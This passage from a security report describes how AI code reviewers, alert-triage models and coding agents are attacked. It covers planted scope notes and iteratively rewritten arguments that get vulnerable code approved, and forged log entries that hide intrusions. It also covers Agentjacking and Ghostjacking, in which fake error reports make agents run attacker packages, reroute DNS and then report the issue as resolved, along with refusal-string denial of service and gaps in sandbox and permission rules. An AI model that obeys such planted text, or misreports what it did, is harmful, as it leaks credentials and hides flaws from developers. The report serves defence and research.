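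Versions of this attack for the other assistants worked on GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 and all three Gemini models. The two Gemini Flash models and GPT-4o mini also approved the code when the pull request's description contained a made-up audit notice. Since the flaw was subtle, these runs don't show whether a scope note could hide a flaw as obvious as a hard-coded password.

To suppress a finding, the assistant only has to read code and post a comment. Any reviewer must be able to do both, so taking away its other tools, such as a shell, doesn't help. The attack also leaves little evidence, because the review looks ordinary except that it omits the vulnerability, whereas a theft leaves an odd command in the log or a token in a comment. GitInject's automatic checks could detect a leaked token but not an omitted finding, so the team had an AI judge score these runs and then read every verdict themselves.

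The planted CLAUDE.md is the best remaining clue, because it appears in the pull request's list of changed files. A maintainer who reads that list may well notice it, but a project that merges whatever the assistant approves has nobody to check. Few maintainers would think to rerun the review without the file.

### Arguments instead of instructions

An attacker can also get a flaw past a reviewer by arguing for it. Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, wrote pull requests that undid the fixes for 33 vulnerabilities in 20 open-source projects. They submitted these to private copies of the projects, each with the AI reviewer that the project used. With neutral descriptions, Claude Code rejected 16 of 17 and CodeRabbit, a commercial review service, rejected 13 of 16. CodeRabbit's three misses came from a bug in its software.

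Stock phrases, such as a claim that an expert had written the code, didn't help the attacker. Of the 264 pull requests the researchers tried with such claims, only one did better than the neutral version, and it failed in all five repeats. Some claims made the reviewer more suspicious. In one review, Claude Code wrote that real security engineers wouldn't need to state their credentials in code comments.

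Tailored arguments worked far better. A language model wrote an argument for each change. If the reviewer rejected the change, the model revised the argument to answer the objections, up to ten times, but left the vulnerable code as it was. Of the 33 pull requests, 32 passed, including all 17 that Claude Code reviewed, each within four rewrites. Four of the 32 had also passed with a neutral description, so the arguments changed the outcome for 28 of the other 29.

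One description contained a bogus proof that unauthorised access was mathematically impossible, and Claude Code rated the change 10 out of 10 for security. Against CodeRabbit, the attacker's model put the name of a text-cleaning function into a comment. CodeRabbit searched the file for that function, found the comment and dropped its objection.

Each round cost less than $2, and the attacker could practise on a private copy, then submit only the polished version to the real project. The approvals were also usually repeatable. When the researchers resubmitted each successful pull request five times, Claude Code accepted 76% of the resubmissions and CodeRabbit accepted 66%.

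Newer reviewers have resisted this kind of persuasion much better. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers*, tried it on 159 known vulnerabilities, with up to five rounds for each. The attacks succeeded 8.2% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and 1.3% against GPT-5.5. Better models may explain only part of the drop. These reviewers could run the code, which Alexopoulos and colleagues hadn't allowed Claude Code to do, and an attack counted as a success only if the approved code was still exploitable in a test.

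Gong and colleagues had more success when they let the attacker change the code. The attacker fixed the fault the reviewer had named but left the code exploitable in another way. For example, in a package that serves files over the web, the reviewer objected to a check that let requests reach neighbouring folders. The attacker repaired the check, but the package still followed links to files outside its folder, and the reviewer approved it. This worked on 20.8% of the vulnerabilities with Sonnet 5 as the reviewer and 15.7% with GPT-5.5. When the attacker could also edit the description and reply to the reviewer, the rate against Sonnet 5 rose to 44.0%.

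The reviewer's explanations helped attackers. An attacker who read the full comments succeeded 20.8% of the time against Sonnet 5, compared with 11.9% for one who learned only whether the pull request had passed. But hiding the comments would have a serious drawback, because honest contributors need them to fix their mistakes.

### Alerts that never reach an analyst

Attackers can also use prompt injection to suppress security alerts. Monitoring systems raise more alerts than analysts can read, so some companies have a language model label, summarise or close them. The model reads logs, which include text that outsiders choose, such as the web address they requested or the username they tried. An attacker can therefore include instructions for the model in the same request that carries the attack.

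Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested this with GPT-4o mini and synthetic logs, planting text in 120 malicious entries in each condition. A plain order to ignore previous instructions never got the model to label an entry benign, but a forged note from a security administrator worked on 68% of entries. That rate fell to 15% when the prompt marked each field as untrusted data.

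Summaries were easier to corrupt. A fake end-of-log marker followed by a reassuring verdict made the model omit or play down the attack in 96% of cases. Restricting the model to set phrases reduced this to 38%. The corrupted summaries in the undefended test almost never explicitly called an entry benign, so a check for that label would have missed nearly all of them. The exact rates probably don't carry over to current systems, because they come from one small, older model.

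Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, used newer models in a simulation of a large company's network. Plain instructions again did almost nothing. Cover stories worked better, such as a claim that a debugging session had approval for an urgent repair. An attacking model wrote these stories and tried again after each failure, seeing only the verdict. Against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it got 22% of the attacks dismissed at the first attempt and 56% within eight. Against Gemini 4, it got 17% dismissed at the first attempt and no more in the next three, but this sample was small (four of 24 attacks). The percentages for both models exclude attacks that the model had already dismissed with no planted text.

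Models dismiss many real attacks even when no one has planted text to mislead them. In Canale's tests without planted text, Gemini 4 removed about 90% of the false alarms but also removed every alert for 12 of the 39 detected attacks. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) compared five ways of having a model investigate alerts, and each missed at least 40.4% of the attack-related alerts. A company that finds a wrongly closed alert will therefore struggle to tell whether an attacker's text caused the mistake. Separately, attackers can plant false alarms.

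Canale's remedy was to limit what the model could decide. In the complete system, a fixed rule sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, and Gemini 4 could close the rest only when it reported high confidence. An adaptive attacker then failed to hide any of the seven attacks it targeted. That is a small sample, and in three further simulations without such an attacker, Gemini 4 still hid 4 of the 23 attacks that depended on its verdict. The confidence rule added only about 2.5 false alarms a day.

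### Countermeasures and what they cost

GitInject tested several changes to the workflows against the nine attacks that arrive by pull request. It also gave each version five ordinary review tasks, such as spotting a gap in the tests or checking that a fix works, to see whether the reviewer was still useful.

| Change to the workflow | Attacks that still worked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
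| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Don't leave GitHub's token in the project folder | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Restrict the assistant's tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Remove Markdown files before the review | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Let the assistant comment but not merge | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Token, tool and Markdown changes together | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Review only trusted authors' pull requests | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
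| All of these except the limit on merging | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |

The token change takes one line and has no drawback, so the researchers recommend it to every project, with or without an AI reviewer. It doesn't protect the Gemini key, which was never in that folder. Restricting tools stopped the tested thefts of both the token and the key, but it also blocked the one review task that needed a shell.

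Removing Markdown files, the format of CLAUDE.md and its counterparts, was the only easy change that stopped planted scope notes. But it also prevents the reviewer from checking changes to the documentation or reading the project's genuine rules. Attackers may also get around it. Gemini CLI can load custom commands from another type of file, and Anthropic's action supports custom tools written in two programming languages. The team didn't test these as routes for an attack, but a filter for Markdown files would miss them. Restoring the assistant's files from the project's own branch, as Anthropic now does for the MCP list, would keep the owner's rules in place, but it would require a complete list of the files that each assistant loads.

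All nine attacks still worked when the assistant could no longer merge code, by the team's measure, which counted a misleading review or a leaked token as a success. That measure somewhat understates the benefit of the change, because a flaw can't enter the project until a person accepts the code, although that person may be relying on the misleading review.

The three easy changes together left two attacks working. One was the very long description that runs up the bill, which a project could limit by checking the length before starting the model. The other was the made-up audit notice in a pull request's description. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested hiding that kind of text from the reviewer. Removing the description restored detection in 16 of their 32 successful attacks. Also removing the commit messages and code comments restored it in another 12, and the remaining four were those that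 had passed review even with a neutral description. But honest contributors use the same text to explain why a change is needed, so a reviewer without it may misjudge good code.

A more careful review also helps. Gong and colleagues took 33 flawed pull requests that Sonnet 5 had approved and told it to check whether each revision removed the underlying cause of the vulnerability. It caught 23, and the cost of the reviews rose from $12 to $52. Running a conventional code scanner caught 20 for $50. Neither method led the reviewer to reject any genuine fixes for the same vulnerabilities. Switching to a newer model, Fable 5.1, with the ordinary instructions caught 18 for $96.

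Only the author filter stopped all nine attacks, which it did by refusing to review outsiders' work. Every attack in the test came from someone outside the trusted list, so the filter was bound to stop them all. It wouldn't help against a malicious configuration file that someone had already merged. It also removes much of the reason to use an AI reviewer on a public project, where strangers' contributions most need checking.

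Some products restrict who can trigger them by default. OpenAI's *codex-action* runs only for people who can already change the project's code, unless the owner lists other users. The GitInject results apply to workflows that run automatically for anyone, so a project that keeps a restrictive default is much less exposed to strangers.

GitHub also lets a maintainer approve each outsider's workflow before it starts. If the maintainer withholds approval, the model never runs, so it can't leak a token, write a misleading review or cost the owner money. But approval doesn't make the pull request itself any safer, so a maintainer who approves the workflow without opening the changed files leaves the assistant as exposed as before.

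## Fake error reports and forged safety signals

Planted text can make an assistant overlook a real problem or act on one that doesn't exist. In June 2026, the Israeli startup Tenet Security showed that a stranger could send a company a false error report and get the company's coding assistant to run the stranger's code as the fix. Tenet calls this Agentjacking. Other people have planted text that triggers a model's safety system, so that the model stops working.

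### How a stranger files an error

Sentry collects error reports from live software. When a page on a shop's website crashes in a customer's browser, the browser sends Sentry a description of the crash, and the shop's developers later find it in a list of open issues. The browser needs a key called a DSN (Data Source Name) to send the report, so the key has to be in the website's code, where anyone can read it. Sentry tells customers that this is safe because the key lets its holder send reports but not read them. Before coding assistants, a false report probably did little more than waste a developer's time.

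In the attack described in Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026), the attacker copies the DSN from the target's website and sends Sentry an invented error with a "Resolution" section containing a command. When a developer later asks an assistant to fix the open Sentry issues, the assistant fetches them through Sentry's MCP server. The attacker's formatting makes the false section look the same as Sentry's own template, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*. The assistant runs the command, which downloads a package from npm and starts it with the developer's access.

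Tenet used a harmless package of its own. A malicious one could have collected cloud keys, GitHub tokens and the addresses of private repositories.

Tech Jack Solutions advises companies to replace any DSN that has leaked into their repositories. That could help with a program that runs only on a company's own servers, but a website has to publish its new DSN too.

### What the 85% is a share of

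Tenet's three main figures count different things.

| Figure | What Tenet counted | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 2,388 organisations | Organisations with a working DSN in public view | How many connect a coding assistant to Sentry |
| More than 100 agents | Agents that acted on a false report | How many agents read one and ignored it |
| 85% | Successful attempts in controlled tests | The number of attempts |

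The 85% can't be a share of the 2,388 organisations, because that would be about 2,030 of them. The published accounts disagree about what it does measure. Infosecurity Magazine and The Next Web's *Agentjacking* give it as the rate across Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Hyrax (2026) applies it to tests at more than 100 organisations. Callahan (2026), in *Agentjacking*, gives it as the rate against Claude Code alone and treats the 100 agents as a separate result.

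Callahan's version is the most plausible on where the 85% comes from. Tenet could count failed attacks on its own machines, but it had no obvious way to know how many assistants at other companies had read a false report and done nothing. The 85% is therefore probably the share of attempts that worked in Tenet's own tests, perhaps only on Claude Code.

The other result may matter more. Tenet's post describes the 100 agents as part of "controlled testing", but Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that they belonged to real organisations, including a technology company worth about $250 billion, so "controlled" seems to refer to the harmless package. CPO Magazine reported that one false report had taken over all of that company's coding agents, but Tenet's post claims only that agents ran the code at organisations of various sizes. It is unclear how many developers had approved the command at a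 permission prompt and how many had switched the prompts off.

### A finding from a company that sells the defence

Tenet sells software that monitors agents while they run, and its 9 June post concludes that an agent's runtime is "the only place left to catch it". SiliconANGLE (2026) covered the company's launch eight days later.

Tenet's own advice undercuts the claim in its title that nothing catches the attack. In August, it recommended blocking outbound network connections by default, and said this alone would stop both the attacker's download and the leak. A company can set up this ordinary restriction without buying anything from Tenet.

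Nobody appears to have reproduced the figures independently. Tech Jack Solutions calls them self-reported, and CPO Magazine found it unclear whether anyone had used the technique in a real attack. The mechanism has better support. Tenet says Sentry acknowledged the problem, and Callahan reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, classified Agentjacking as a weakness of MCP systems in general. The alliance's view supports Tenet's reasoning but adds no measurements.

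The 85% is high compared with GitInject's results, where most models refused instructions placed in pull requests and issues. The tests differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that an error report comes with a request to act on it.

### Why an alert is a good disguise

An assistant can't do its job if it ignores error reports. Real reports often include a suggested fix, and the developer has asked for a fix, so a false one seems to carry out that request, unlike jqwik's line about deleting code.

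Alerts also normally claim priority. Liu and colleagues' payloads needed such a claim to work, though it looks odd in a file of coding rules. One of Tenet's later payloads was a fake "urgent diagnostic".

Developers review their open errors regularly, and a false one appears in the same list as real ones, so an attacker doesn't have to persuade anyone to download a file or visit a page. Tenet says an attacker could send one payload to thousands of Sentry projects at once.

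Suppose a developer asks an assistant to fix five open errors. Four need small changes to the code, but the fifth report recommends running a diagnostic package that the project has never used. A developer who read that report might wonder why fixing a crash in a customer's browser required running a new program on their own laptop. But the developer may read only the assistant's summary, which lists all five errors as fixed.

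Tenet also told the assistants, in system prompts and in skills (packaged instructions), to ignore untrusted data, but they still ran the command. A similar instruction worked much better in Reflection's tests of its model Beam, but those tests used one fixed attack. An assistant may also fail to recognise a report as untrusted when it comes from a service the developer chose to connect.

### Alerts from a firewall and from another agent

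Tenet extended the attack to two more services in August, at the DEF CON security conference, and called it Ghostjacking. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* describes the version for Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic to websites. The attacker sends a request that Cloudflare's firewall is sure to block, and puts a false security finding in the field where a browser normally identifies itself. The firewall blocks the request and records it word for word.

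When someone asks an assistant to review the requests a firewall blocked, it reads the false finding in the firewall's log and tries to fix the supposed problem. It changes the company's DNS records, which direct web and email traffic to the right machines, so that the traffic goes to the attacker. The assistant then reports the issue as resolved, according to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*.

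This worked nine times out of ten on Claude Code with the model Sonnet 4.6. If Tenet made only ten attempts, the true rate could plausibly be between about 56% and nearly 100%. The attack also needs an assistant that can both read the firewall's log and change the company's settings. Tenet found 48 organisations whose setup might allow it, six of them in the Fortune 500.

Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* opens by calling half of the Fortune 500 vulnerable. That figure is close to the share of those companies that use Datadog (48%) or Cloudflare (42%), but a company that uses either service hasn't necessarily given an assistant access to it.

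The attack on Datadog, a monitoring service, closely resembles the one on Sentry. Tenet found more than 2,700 public keys that would let a stranger write to a company's logs. Claude Code read the false alert, ran the attacker's code and sent out cloud credentials.

The new attack on Sentry added a second agent, Seer, which is Sentry's own AI agent for analysing errors. Seer read the false report and repeated the attacker's remedy as its own conclusion. Cursor, which had asked for the analysis, accepted it and ran the package. The planted command looked even more trustworthy because it was now part of an analysis by Sentry's own product.

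Tenet also had one AI session write the payload for another. The attacking session used each refusal to find wording the target would accept, much as the attacker in Gong and colleagues' tests had used reviewers' comments.

### Who should fix it

Tenet says it reported Agentjacking to Sentry on 3 June. Sentry declined to fix the root of the problem, which it called "technically not defensible", and added a filter for one string from Tenet's payload. The filter blocks exact copies of the payload, but an attacker can use different wording. CPO Magazine reports that Sentry recommended middleware, software that checks data on its way to the model, as the only defence.

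Tenet has given different accounts of where the flaw lies. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2026), Tenet's researchers attributed it to the interaction between Sentry's open intake of reports and Sentry's MCP server. In another statement, quoted by Callahan, Tenet wrote that the weakness lay in how agents handle tool output, "not a flaw in any single product".

Sentry makes a good argument that it can't reliably tell real crash reports from fake ones when they arrive. Its service has to accept reports from strangers' browsers, and a genuine error message can contain almost any text, including commands. If Sentry required a secret key, websites could no longer report errors directly from a visitor's browser.

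That argument is weaker for the MCP server, since Sentry decides how the server presents a report. Sentry could strip out the formatting that imitates its own advice and label every field that came from outside. Such labels made forged notes much less effective in Pandey and Bhujang's tests on security logs, though some still worked. Seer is also Sentry's own product, and it shouldn't present a stranger's command as its own finding.

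But labels that stop most attacks aren't enough when one success can expose a company's cloud keys. The damage happens when the assistant runs a newly downloaded program. Sentry can't control that step, but the developers of Claude Code, Cursor and Codex can, and so can the companies that decide what their assistants may do without asking. They have to provide the main protection, because the same attack can come through any service that shows an assistant text from outsiders.

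Tenet's free tool for Cursor and Claude Code, agent-jackstop, works mostly at that step. It blocks outbound connections by default, requires a person's approval for every command and stops programs from reading credentials. It also tells the assistant to treat tool output as untrusted, although Tenet found that such instructions failed when used alone.

### Planted text that makes a model stop

Planted text can also halt an assistant by triggering the safety system around its model. That system is often a separate program, called a classifier or guardrail, that monitors the model's inputs and outputs. JFrog's *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* stresses that a guardrail's response doesn't reflect the model's own judgement. The model may be able to analyse a malicious file, but if the guardrail reacts first, the user gets a refusal instead of the analysis.

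Anthropic used to publish a test string that made Claude's service refuse to continue. In September 2025, the string appeared in *Handle streaming refusals*, a page of Anthropic's API documentation. Developers need a way to test that their software can handle a refusal that cuts off a response halfway. But anyone else could put the same string into text that Claude would read.

Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, put the magic string in a file, and Claude stopped as soon as it read the file. Frichette notes that the technique also affected Claude Code, so a contributor to a public project could have halted any Claude Code session that opened a source file containing the string. At least one programmer reported adding it to a file in a public repository, without knowing whether it had any effect.

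The blogger aphyr found that Claude ignored the string in the ordinary text of a web page and reacted only when the page marked it as code. Claude also often read a stored copy of a page instead of fetching the current one, so a newly planted string might not reach it.

Anthropic's documentation warned that when the string did work, refusals would continue until the developer removed the offending turn from the conversation. Clearing the conversation wouldn't be enough if the next session read the same text. *The Refusal String Attack* (clawtom, 2026) describes a scheduled Claude task that stopped every time it fetched a certain Wikipedia talk page, where someone had posted the string with a comment about testing "the claude killswitch". Finding the cause took twelve hours because there was no error message, and the problem could equally have been a timeout or a bug.

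Anthropic has since disabled the string. Frichette reports that it had stopped working by May 2026, and that month's version of Anthropic's documentation, *Streaming refusals*, doesn't include it. The November 2026 version of *Handle streaming refusals* describes a field that gives the type of policy behind each refusal, which should make a case like clawtom's quicker to diagnose.

Attackers can still try to provoke a refusal with text that looks dangerous. The security company ESET found a comment asking for help with building a nuclear weapon in a script that a Russia-aligned group had used against a target in Ukraine. The computer skips comments when it runs the script, but an AI scanner reads them, and the attackers apparently hoped that its guardrail would end the scan before it reached the malicious code. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026)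 discusses spyware that used the same trick. Conventional scanners, which search for known patterns or watch what a program does, still work on such files.

### Obeying a false alarm or stopping for one

Running a fake fix is usually much worse for a developer than having the assistant stop without explanation. The attacker's program can copy every credential within reach in seconds, and the developer can replace the credentials but can't undo the theft. If the assistant just stops, the attacker gains no access and the developer loses little beyond time. Work can continue once someone finds and removes the planted text.

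The difference shrinks when the assistant is itself a security check. Suppose a company's AI scanner examines 1,000 files a night and its guardrail stops it on three. If the software counts only the problems found, the morning report lists 1,000 files scanned and no problems, although the scanner never finished three of them. Anthropic warns that a refusal arrives as a successful response, so a monitoring system that looks only for errors will miss it.

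The remedy is to treat a refusal as a failed check. Frichette suggests passing the task to a fixed rule or a person, and raising an alarm when refusals become frequent. Anthropic recommends retrying on another Claude model, which may finish the scan but could also refuse. Few ordinary scripts mention nuclear weapons, so a file that makes a scanner stop for that reason deserves a closer look.

A more cautious assistant is less likely to apply a fake fix but easier for an attacker to stall. If it stopped to ask a person about every suspicious command in an error report, Agentjacking would rarely succeed unnoticed. But a stranger with the public key could then send 500 false reports, and the developer would have to answer 500 questions before the assistant reached the real errors. That would be a serious nuisance, though most companies would prefer it to losing their cloud keys.

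## Permission rules and sandboxes in Claude Code, Copilot and Codex

Even a model that rarely obeys planted text can do serious damage with a developer's access, so coding assistants also have limits that don't depend on the model's judgement. Teaching slides from UT Austin divide these limits into what the assistant can access and when it must ask for approval. A sandbox limits what the assistant's commands can access. Permission rules mostly determine when the assistant must ask, though they can also forbid an action.

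### What Claude Code does without asking

Claude Code has six permission modes. In Manual mode, it can read project files and run a built-in set of read-only commands without approval, but it needs the user's approval for most actions that edit files, run other commands or use the network. A more relaxed mode also lets it edit files and do routine file work, such as copying and moving, without approval. Plan mode lets it explore a project but blocks edits until the user approves a plan. A mode for automated jobs blocks any action that would need approval, since nobody is there to give it. In auto mode, an AI classifier reviews actions so the user doesn't have to. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions start interactive sessions in auto mode.

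The sixth mode, bypassPermissions, removes nearly all the prompts. Claude Code can then run commands, contact websites and change its own settings files without asking. Deny rules still block actions, and rules that require a prompt still trigger one. Claude Code also asks before running a command that it recognises as deleting a critical folder, unless the user has turned that check off. Anthropic recommends this mode only inside a container or virtual machine, where the assistant can't damage the rest of the computer.

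Anthropic explains that a project's settings files can't turn on bypassPermissions or auto mode. This restriction matters because a stranger may have written those files.

### How allow and deny rules combine

Developers can add rules that allow an action, require the user's approval for it or deny it. Anthropic says Claude Code checks the deny rules first, then the rules that require approval, then the allow rules, and stops at the first match. A narrow allow rule therefore can't make an exception to a broad deny rule. If a team denies all AWS commands and allows the one that lists storage buckets, Claude Code blocks the listing too. To permit the listing, the team would have to narrow the deny rule.

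The harness enforces these rules, so a payload that manipulates the model doesn't change them, and neither does an instruction in CLAUDE.md. But rules for shell commands match the command's text, and there are often several ways to write the same command. For example, a rule that blocks pushing code to a server can miss a push with an extra option in the middle of the command. Anthropic says such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program".

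Allow rules can also permit more than the developer meant. Some development tools start other programs, and a rule that allows everything run through such a tool also allows deletions run through it. However, Claude Code checks each part of a chained command separately, so an attacker can't just add a forbidden command to the end of an allowed one.

### The gaps GitHub found in VS Code

In May 2025, a GitHub tester tried to make Copilot take harmful actions in Visual Studio Code's agent mode without the user's confirmation. Copilot could read project files without asking, but it asked before using any tool from an MCP server or sensitive tools such as the one that installs editor extensions. GitHub treated these confirmations as the main defence against prompt injection, but the tester found three ways around them.

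The token theft described earlier worked because the editor's tool for fetching web pages didn't need the user's approval to open trusted sites, and it treated the tester's address as trusted because a trusted name appeared later in it. The tester also stole the token through a built-in browser meant for previewing local websites, which opened outside sites without approval. The editor now requires approval before either tool opens a new address.

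The remaining gap was that Copilot saved file changes to disk before the user chose whether to keep or undo them. In the test, a planted issue got Copilot to change the setting that controls how an MCP server starts. The editor immediately reloaded its settings and opened the program named there, a harmless calculator, before the tester could react. Outside researchers used the same gap to turn on a setting that approves every tool call without confirmation.

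GitHub and the editor's developers stopped the agent from editing files outside the project and required confirmation before it changes sensitive files, such as settings. They also let users choose which tools the model can use, and let organisations forbid some features. Opening an unfamiliar project in restricted mode disables Copilot chat, which is safe but prevents developers from using it for help with that project.

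Claude Code had a similar gap. It read a project's settings before asking whether the developer trusted the folder, so an attacker could put a command in those settings that ran before the question appeared. Researchers reported three such flaws between mid-2025 and January 2026, and Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code wait for the developer to accept before reading the settings. In both products, the approval prompts failed because an action that looked routine, such as loading settings or saving an edit, could start a program.

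### How Claude Code's sandbox enforces its limits

The operating system enforces a sandbox's limits, so they apply however a command is written. Anthropic introduced a sandbox for Claude Code in October 2025 in *Beyond permission prompts*. The sandbox uses Seatbelt, which is built into macOS, or a program called bubblewrap on Linux. Its limits also apply to any program that a command starts, so a script can't escape them by calling another script.

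Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. It doesn't run directly on Windows, and if it can't start on another system, Claude Code normally runs the commands without it. A company that relies on the sandbox can choose a setting that prevents Claude Code from starting when the sandbox can't.

Sandboxed commands can write to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the developer adds. Within the project, the sandbox blocks changes to the files from which Claude Code loads settings and code, because a command that changed them could give itself more permissions. This blocks the method that GitHub's tester used in the other editor, at least for shell commands.

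The limits on reading are much looser. By default, sandboxed commands in Claude Code can read nearly the whole computer, including files that hold credentials. Developers have to list the credentials they want to hide, because Claude Code has no built-in list.

Sandboxed commands can reach the network only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that passes on connections. The proxy compares each site's name with a list of approved sites, which starts empty. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the developer the first time a command needs a new site.

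A sandbox needs to restrict both file changes and network access. Suppose a developer runs a test that contains malicious code. If the sandbox only blocks changes to files outside the project, the code can still read a key to the company's servers and send it to an attacker. If the sandbox only blocks network access, the code can't send the key, but it can add a line to a file that runs whenever the developer opens a terminal. That line will then run outside the sandbox with full network access.

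Researchers have found ways to escape several coding assistants' sandboxes, and vendors have patched them.

### What the 84% cut in prompts measures

Anthropic reported that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. This doesn't measure how many attacks sandboxing stopped or how much damage it prevented, and Anthropic didn't say how many people or sessions the figure covered.

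The reduction comes from letting Claude Code run sandboxed commands without asking. Developers can instead keep the usual prompts and use the sandbox as an extra limit, but this saves little or no clicking. Those who choose fewer prompts no longer see most commands before they run, but the sandbox limits what those commands can reach. That is probably a good trade for most people, because users approve about 93% of prompts anyway, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026).

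But sandboxed commands can change and delete files in the project folder, including the tests that jqwik's message targeted, without a permission prompt.

### Tools that run outside the sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. The built-in tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages run outside it. Local MCP servers and hooks (commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points in a session) also run outside it.

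According to a University of Vermont guide, Claude Code's file tools and shell commands can reach the same files but are subject to different controls. If a developer blocks a key file only in the sandbox settings, shell commands can't open it but Claude Code's reading tool still can. A permission rule that denies reading the file blocks both, because Claude Code also applies such rules to the sandbox.

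MCP servers can leave a larger gap, because a local server with a database password can delete records even when every shell command runs inside the sandbox. Permission rules still apply to the server's tools, so a developer can require approval for the tool that deletes records.

Claude may also retry a command outside the sandbox when the sandbox's limits cause it to fail. In Manual mode, the developer sees a prompt marked "unsandboxed" before the retry. But a saved allow rule that matches the command also approves the retry, so a developer who once told Claude Code to stop asking about a download program has also let that program run outside the sandbox. A strict setting turns off these retries. The bypassPermissions mode, which removes the prompts, also lets commands run outside the sandbox on a retry and reach unapproved sites, unless the developer has added stricter settings.

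Some ordinary tools, such as Docker, don't work in the sandbox, and most database programs can't connect from inside it even when the developer has approved the site. Developers usually solve this by exempting a command, which then runs with their full access. If the exempted command is a script in the project folder, Claude can edit the script and then run it outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", and a developer tired of maintaining it may well write exemptions that are too broad.

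Anthropic says the shell sandbox isn't enough by itself when Claude Code runs unattended. It recommends running all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or a version of the sandbox that wraps the entire program. The same limits then apply to the shell, the file tools and local MCP servers.

### Codex and Copilot's cloud agent

Codex has one setting for what its commands can access and another for when it needs the user's approval. In 2025, its sandbox had three levels: reading only, writing within the project, and no limits. The middle level blocked network access unless the user allowed it. Codex normally started with its sandbox on, whereas Claude Code's is off until someone enables it.

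Because the settings are separate, a developer can turn off all the prompts and keep the sandbox. A command that needs more access then fails instead of waiting for approval. But Codex also had an option that removed both the prompts and the sandbox, giving it the developer's full access. As Bolin noted, Codex leaves MCP tools to enforce their own guardrails, so they can create the same gap as in Claude Code.

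Copilot's cloud agent works on a temporary machine hosted by GitHub, so it can't access files on the developer's laptop. In 2025, a firewall limited that machine to GitHub and a default list of other sites, most of which supplied software packages. The firewall covered the agent's shell commands but not MCP servers. It also couldn't block GitHub itself, the route that Guan's attack used.

Claude Code's cloud sessions also run on a remote machine with a network allowlist, and they keep the developer's GitHub token outside that machine. Commands run there get a more limited credential. When Claude sends code to GitHub, a proxy checks the request, for example that it goes only to the branch chosen for the session, and then attaches the real token. Planted text therefore can't make Claude reveal the token, but it could still make Claude put other private data into that branch.

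### Leaks through an approved site

An allowlist specifies which sites a program may contact, but most sites have more than one function. Anthropic learned this from a flaw in Claude Cowork, its desktop assistant for office work, which runs code in a virtual machine. The allowlist had to include Anthropic's API because Cowork can't work without it, but that API also accepts file uploads.

An outside researcher put a file with hidden instructions and an attacker's API key into the user's folder. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because the connection was to an approved site. Anthropic fixed the flaw with another proxy, which rejects any key that doesn't belong to the session. Anthropic now thinks of each approved site as "a capability grant" that covers everything the site can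 do.

A developer who approves GitHub so that Claude Code can fetch a library has also approved a site where an attacker can receive data. By default, Claude Code's proxy doesn't inspect the contents of encrypted connections, so it can't distinguish a download from an upload of private files. Anthropic warns users to consider this risk before approving such broad sites.

The allowlist would still help against a false error report like Tenet's. If the developer has approved npm, the assistant can download the attacker's package, but the package can't send credentials to a server that isn't on the list. The attacker would have to send them through one of the approved sites.

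Anthropic also tested what happens when the user supplies the malicious instructions. In February 2026, one of its researchers emailed a colleague a prompt for Claude Code, disguised as ordinary work. Its setup steps included an instruction to read the colleague's AWS credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the user, it did not look like an injection. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access could have stopped the theft.

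### Saved approvals that exposed passwords

Permission features can also leak credentials without an attack. When Claude Code asks to run a command, the developer can choose "Yes, and don't ask again". Claude Code then saves an allow rule in a settings file inside the project. The rule is often the exact command, which may include a database password. If the developer publishes the project with that file, anyone can read the password.

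In November 2026, the security company Apiiro reported finding 104,185 copies of the file in public GitHub repositories. According to Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026), 1,122 of them (1.1%) contained at least one secret. Together, those 1,122 files held 1,379 different secrets, though InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) mistakenly gives 1,122 as the number of secrets. Apiiro found another 1,160 secrets in places such as old versions of projects, shared settings files and saved chats, which brings the total to the 2,539 given in Cornelißen's *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (2026).

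More than a third of the 1,379 secrets were for direct access to a database. Others included 23 AWS keys and 42 tokens for GitHub, GitLab and npm, some of which may allow the holder to publish code, as Cline's stolen token did. Apiiro didn't test whether the secrets still worked, but one company confirmed that its key had been live.

Settings files are more likely to contain secrets as developers save more approvals in them. Cornelißen reports that one in ten settings files larger than 8 kilobytes contained a secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 of those under 500 bytes.

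Claude Code tries to keep the file private by configuring Git, the version control program, to ignore it. This setting applies only on the developer's own computer and has no effect if Git already tracks the file.

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, said that people had created the exposed files by hand and added them to their projects. Apiiro's evidence makes this doubtful as a general explanation. In 539 of the 1,105 repositories it traced, a commit listing Claude as a co-author had changed the file. This suggests that Claude Code was often involved, though it doesn't show whether Claude chose to include the file or the developer told it to commit everything.

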